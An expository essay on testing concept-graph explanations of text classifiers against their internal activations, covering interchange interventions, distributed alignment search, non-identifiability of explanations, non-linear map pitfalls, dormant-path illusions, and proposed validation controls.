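A concept graph can be tested against a classifier's computation once someone specifies which activations represent each concept. If the graph has an arrow from light sensitivity to the label, changing the activations that represent light sensitivity should change the label in the way the graph implies. Formally, a graph is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the graph and making the matching change to the network's activations always lead to the same output.

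### Swapping one activation

Researchers usually make the matching change with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run the network on a source text and record the activations matched to a concept, then run it on a base text and replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations. In one example, the prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the value of the continent feature is replaced with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the model then answers "Asia", the feature seems to encode the continent. After the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". If it doesn't, the feature encodes more than the continent.

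Write N for the network, G for the graph, b for the base text and s for the source text. A swap of concept C, matched to activations V, succeeds if

N(b, with V taken from s) = G(b, with C taken from s)

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs of texts for which the swap succeeds.

In an invented example, a classifier outputs "migraine" when a post mentions light sensitivity but not fever. The network computes two activations, h₁ and h₂, and outputs "migraine" when h₁ − h₂ is above 0.5. The hypothesis is that h₁ represents light sensitivity.

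| Run | Light sensitivity | Fever | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base post | absent | absent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | other |
| Source post | present | present | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | other |
| Base post with h₁ from the source | — | — | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | migraine |

In the graph, giving the base post the source's light sensitivity produces a patient with light sensitivity and no fever, so the label should be "migraine". After the corresponding swap, the network also predicts "migraine". Neither post originally had that label, so the swap did more than copy the source's answer.

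Swapping in the other direction also succeeds. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines IIA over all pairs, including each text paired with itself, so the IIA here is 4 out of 4. If we had matched light sensitivity to h₂ instead, both swaps between different posts would fail. The IIA would still be 50%, entirely from the two posts paired with themselves, which pass because those swaps change nothing.

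A real network may spread a concept over many units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles this by learning a rotation of the activations. It swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, then rotates back. Training adjusts only the rotation, so that the network's outputs after a swap match the graph's as often as possible.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as exclusive-or, the rule behind the invented sarcasm detector. That detector could look for praise of a bad meal or a complaint about a good meal, and label the review sarcastic if it finds either. It could instead check that at least one of "positive wording" and "good meal" is true, and then that they aren't both true. The two procedures give every review the same label but use different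 intermediate steps.

One of the networks had two hidden layers of three units, small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. They could read the units of each circuit as logic gates in 536 different ways on average, for about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

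As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond four did not reduce it further.

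Some of these explanations are counted separately even though they differ little. For one network, two of the formulas that fit were "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". Their steps match the same units, with true and false swapped, so most people would call them the same explanation. But the step "A or B" also matched two different units equally well, and the two choices give genuinely different accounts of where the network computes that step.

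It's uncertain how far this applies to language models. The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should explain why.

### A flexible enough map fits almost any algorithm

DAS allows only linear maps between activations and concepts, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, with perfect IIA. The theorem assumes that:

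- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- every layer preserves all the information about the input
- in every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task

Roughly speaking, the second assumption means that the input can be identified from the activations. The map can then contain the algorithm's answer for that input, and the third assumption means that it can output activations that produce that answer. The map itself therefore performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to explain.

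To see whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task with Mary and John and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. After training, only the two largest models had learned the task, but a non-linear map achieved perfect IIA on models of every size while their weights were still random. The largest model began to get the task right at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA from the start. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

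The experimental results were not always as strong as the theorem. On a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the IIA for one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small in that case.

The non-linear maps also had low IIA when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing with new names, or with new symptoms and phrasings for patients' posts, can therefore show that a map has memorized its examples. Another control is to run the same search on an untrained network, where a high score must come from the map.

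Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the danger, but a linear map misses concepts that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

### A path that is normally inactive

Even a linear map can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden units. The units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. They swap activations along a direction v using

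h_new = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v

where h comes from the base input and h′ from the source.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₃ from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, swapped along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps make the output 5. The signal normally travels through h₃, but the last swap doesn't change h₃. Instead, it takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which has no connection to the output, and uses it to activate h₂, which is always zero on real inputs. The direction looks like where the network stores x if we check only the output.

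Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name came first, once in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and once in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much each swap reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

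| Activations swapped | Reduction in the gap | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, all units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward layer, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole feed-forward layer did not help change the answer, yet swapping one direction within it closed almost half the gap. Most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, whereas the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. They expect the problem to be common in feed-forward layers, partly because so many directions there have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, this is true of at least 2,304 of a layer's 3,072 dimensions.

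In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that h₃ in the toy network would also fail the check, although everyone agrees that it carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves a shorter vector, and swapping along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

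That result depends on leaving the vector short. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and it gives 2.6 without. So the check can't identify the misleading direction in this network either way, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the check. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange their roles. They think the distinction is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

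Wu and colleagues also consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the gap in scores because several components often contribute to one answer, and three components with effects this large would change it. IIA misses these partial effects, but halving the gap can mean moving a probability only from 0.505 to 0.5025. For a concept graph, we would want an IIA much higher than 4%. Even a high IIA doesn't rule out a dormant path, though, because the misleading swap in the toy network always gives the right output.

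A direction that changes the model's answers through a dormant path can still be used to control the model, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a patient a particular diagnosis. That explanation has to identify the path that was active at the time.

### Finding the texts on which a graph holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that a graph is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some texts and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a way to tell which. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly and choose a match between a concept and some activations. They connect two inputs if swapping those activations between them succeeds in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

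Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a statement that is true half the time. One early location had an IIA of about 78% when tested as encoding the final answer. The method produced a group in which "o₁ and o₂" was always false, so the answer was simply o₃. This suggests that the location carries only o₃. The score is consistent with that, because such a location would match the final answer in 81% of random swaps. They then added "o₁ and o₂" to the graph as a separate step and repeated the process until they recovered the whole formula.

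In a second task, Gemma 2 2B had to remember which person went with which object across ten groups of words. A graph in which the model looks up a group by its position matched the model's computation for the first three groups and the last, but not for the six in between. Only 24% of all pairs of inputs were connected. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose to 98% on inputs selected by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features.

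A high score within a group supports the graph only if the concept takes different values within that group. In a third task, Li and colleagues looked for a representation of a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% in a group consisting mostly of English-speaking cities. Swapping one English-speaking city's language for another's should not change the output, so almost any activations with little effect on the output would score well in that group.

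### Predicting the effect of new edits

These findings suggest a sequence of tests for a learned concept graph, such as the one Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues build from a model's answers. The first test doesn't require access to activations. We fix the graph and its fitted equations, then have new texts edited by people or by a language model that wasn't used to build the graph. For each edit, we record the graph's predicted label before running the classifier.

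This is a harder test than predicting labels from parent concepts, as Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues did. In the headache example, a graph in which only headache affects the label predicts the correct label for most of the original posts, but it wrongly predicts that the label will change whenever we add or remove only the headache.

To test the arrows between concepts, we should give the graph the original annotations and the target of the edit, and have it predict the other annotations as well as the label. If we give it the annotations of the edited text, it only has to predict the label from the concepts, which doesn't test those arrows. An arrow from headache to light sensitivity would then imply that adding a headache to the text changes how the model annotates light sensitivity, even when the words about light stay the same.

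If a graph succeeded on enough varied edits, we could rule out that it only reflects correlations in the original texts. Using a new rewriter also makes it less likely that the graph describes the first rewriter's habits. We still would not know how the network produces the label, since two networks with the same outputs would get the same score.

### Comparing with shuffled graphs and with no graph

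A good score on edits means little without a comparison. One option is to compare the graph with shuffled versions that keep the same concepts and the same number of arrows into each node, but draw those arrows from randomly chosen concepts. We refit each shuffled graph and score it on the same edits. Matching the number of arrows avoids the advantage that larger sets of parents had in Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' comparison.

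Shuffling a graph's arrows is a less informative test when the graph is small. If two of five concepts have arrows into the label, there are only ten possible pairs of parents, so a discovery method that chose at random would pick the best pair one time in ten. If every concept has an arrow into the label, shuffling those arrows changes nothing.

The graph can also be compared with predictors that don't use one, such as a regression on all the concepts or a small language model fine-tuned to imitate the classifier's labels from the text. If the regression predicts the effects of edits as well as the graph does, the graph's accuracy comes from its list of concepts, and the arrows add nothing. If the text-based predictor does much better, the label probably depends on something outside the graph, or on combinations of concepts that the graph's equations can't express.

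If a graph beats its shuffled versions and the regression, its arrows carry information about the effects of edits. Some of this information may still come from side effects of the editing, which can produce arrows between concepts that don't affect each other inside the classifier. People could reduce this problem by checking the edits concept by concept.

### Planting a known rule

For a commercial model, nobody knows the right graph. We can instead fine-tune a model to follow a rule we chose, then run the whole discovery procedure on it, including the steps in which the model proposes and annotates concepts. For example, we could train it to answer "migraine" exactly when a post mentions light sensitivity, and check on edited posts that it follows the rule. We would then give the discovery procedure posts in which headache is strongly correlated with light sensitivity. A good procedure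 should draw an arrow from light sensitivity to the label and none from headache.

Testing a procedure takes more than one planted rule, because it may handle single causes well and fail on exclusive-or. It is also useful to plant a rule in which two concepts affect the label separately, since any arrow between those concepts must then come from something other than the rule.

Recovering many planted rules would show that the procedure can find the right causes of a label in at least some language models, but the model we care about may use many more concepts or use them less consistently. Failing to recover them would be more informative, because we should have little trust in a method on complicated rules if it misses simple ones.

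Generating the labels from a known rule also doesn't determine which internal steps the model uses to compute them. Li and colleagues point out that their model could have computed (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃), which always gives the same answer as their formula, (o₁ and o₂) or o₃. They conclude that it used the intended steps, because they found "o₁ and o₂" in its activations. Méloux and colleagues' results are a reason to search just as hard for "o₁ or o₃" before rejecting the alternative. Researchers can know the internal steps in advance only by training the model to use them, as *InterpBench* does.

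### Swapping activations in the classifier

The last test applies interchange interventions to the classification run itself. Outsiders can do this for two of the three models that Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues studied, but not for the third, Gemini. Meherab and colleagues changed a number in the fitted graph, which does not count as this kind of test because it leaves the network unchanged.

For each concept, we would look for a linear direction using one set of posts and measure IIA on posts with different patients and phrasings. The swaps should involve posts that differ in the concept, and some should call for a label that neither post had originally. Several controls follow from the results above:

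- the same search on an untrained copy of the network
- the same search with shuffled graphs
- a swap of the whole component, to see whether a direction has an effect that the component as a whole lacks
- a check that swapping one concept leaves alone the concepts that don't depend on it

An arrow between two concepts also implies an order of computation. If headache affects light sensitivity inside the classifier, the network must represent headache first, and swapping that representation should change the later activations for light sensitivity. If the network computes both from the text in the same layer, the arrow can't describe a step between them.

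If a graph passes with these controls, that is evidence that its concepts correspond to something the classifier uses, and that the match isn't due only to a flexible map. The evidence covers only the posts and swaps in the test, and Li and colleagues' method can show which kinds of posts those are. Other graphs could also pass. The fairest way to compare rival graphs is to put them through the same search and look for a swap on which they predict different labels. If no such swap exists, these tests can't distinguish between them.
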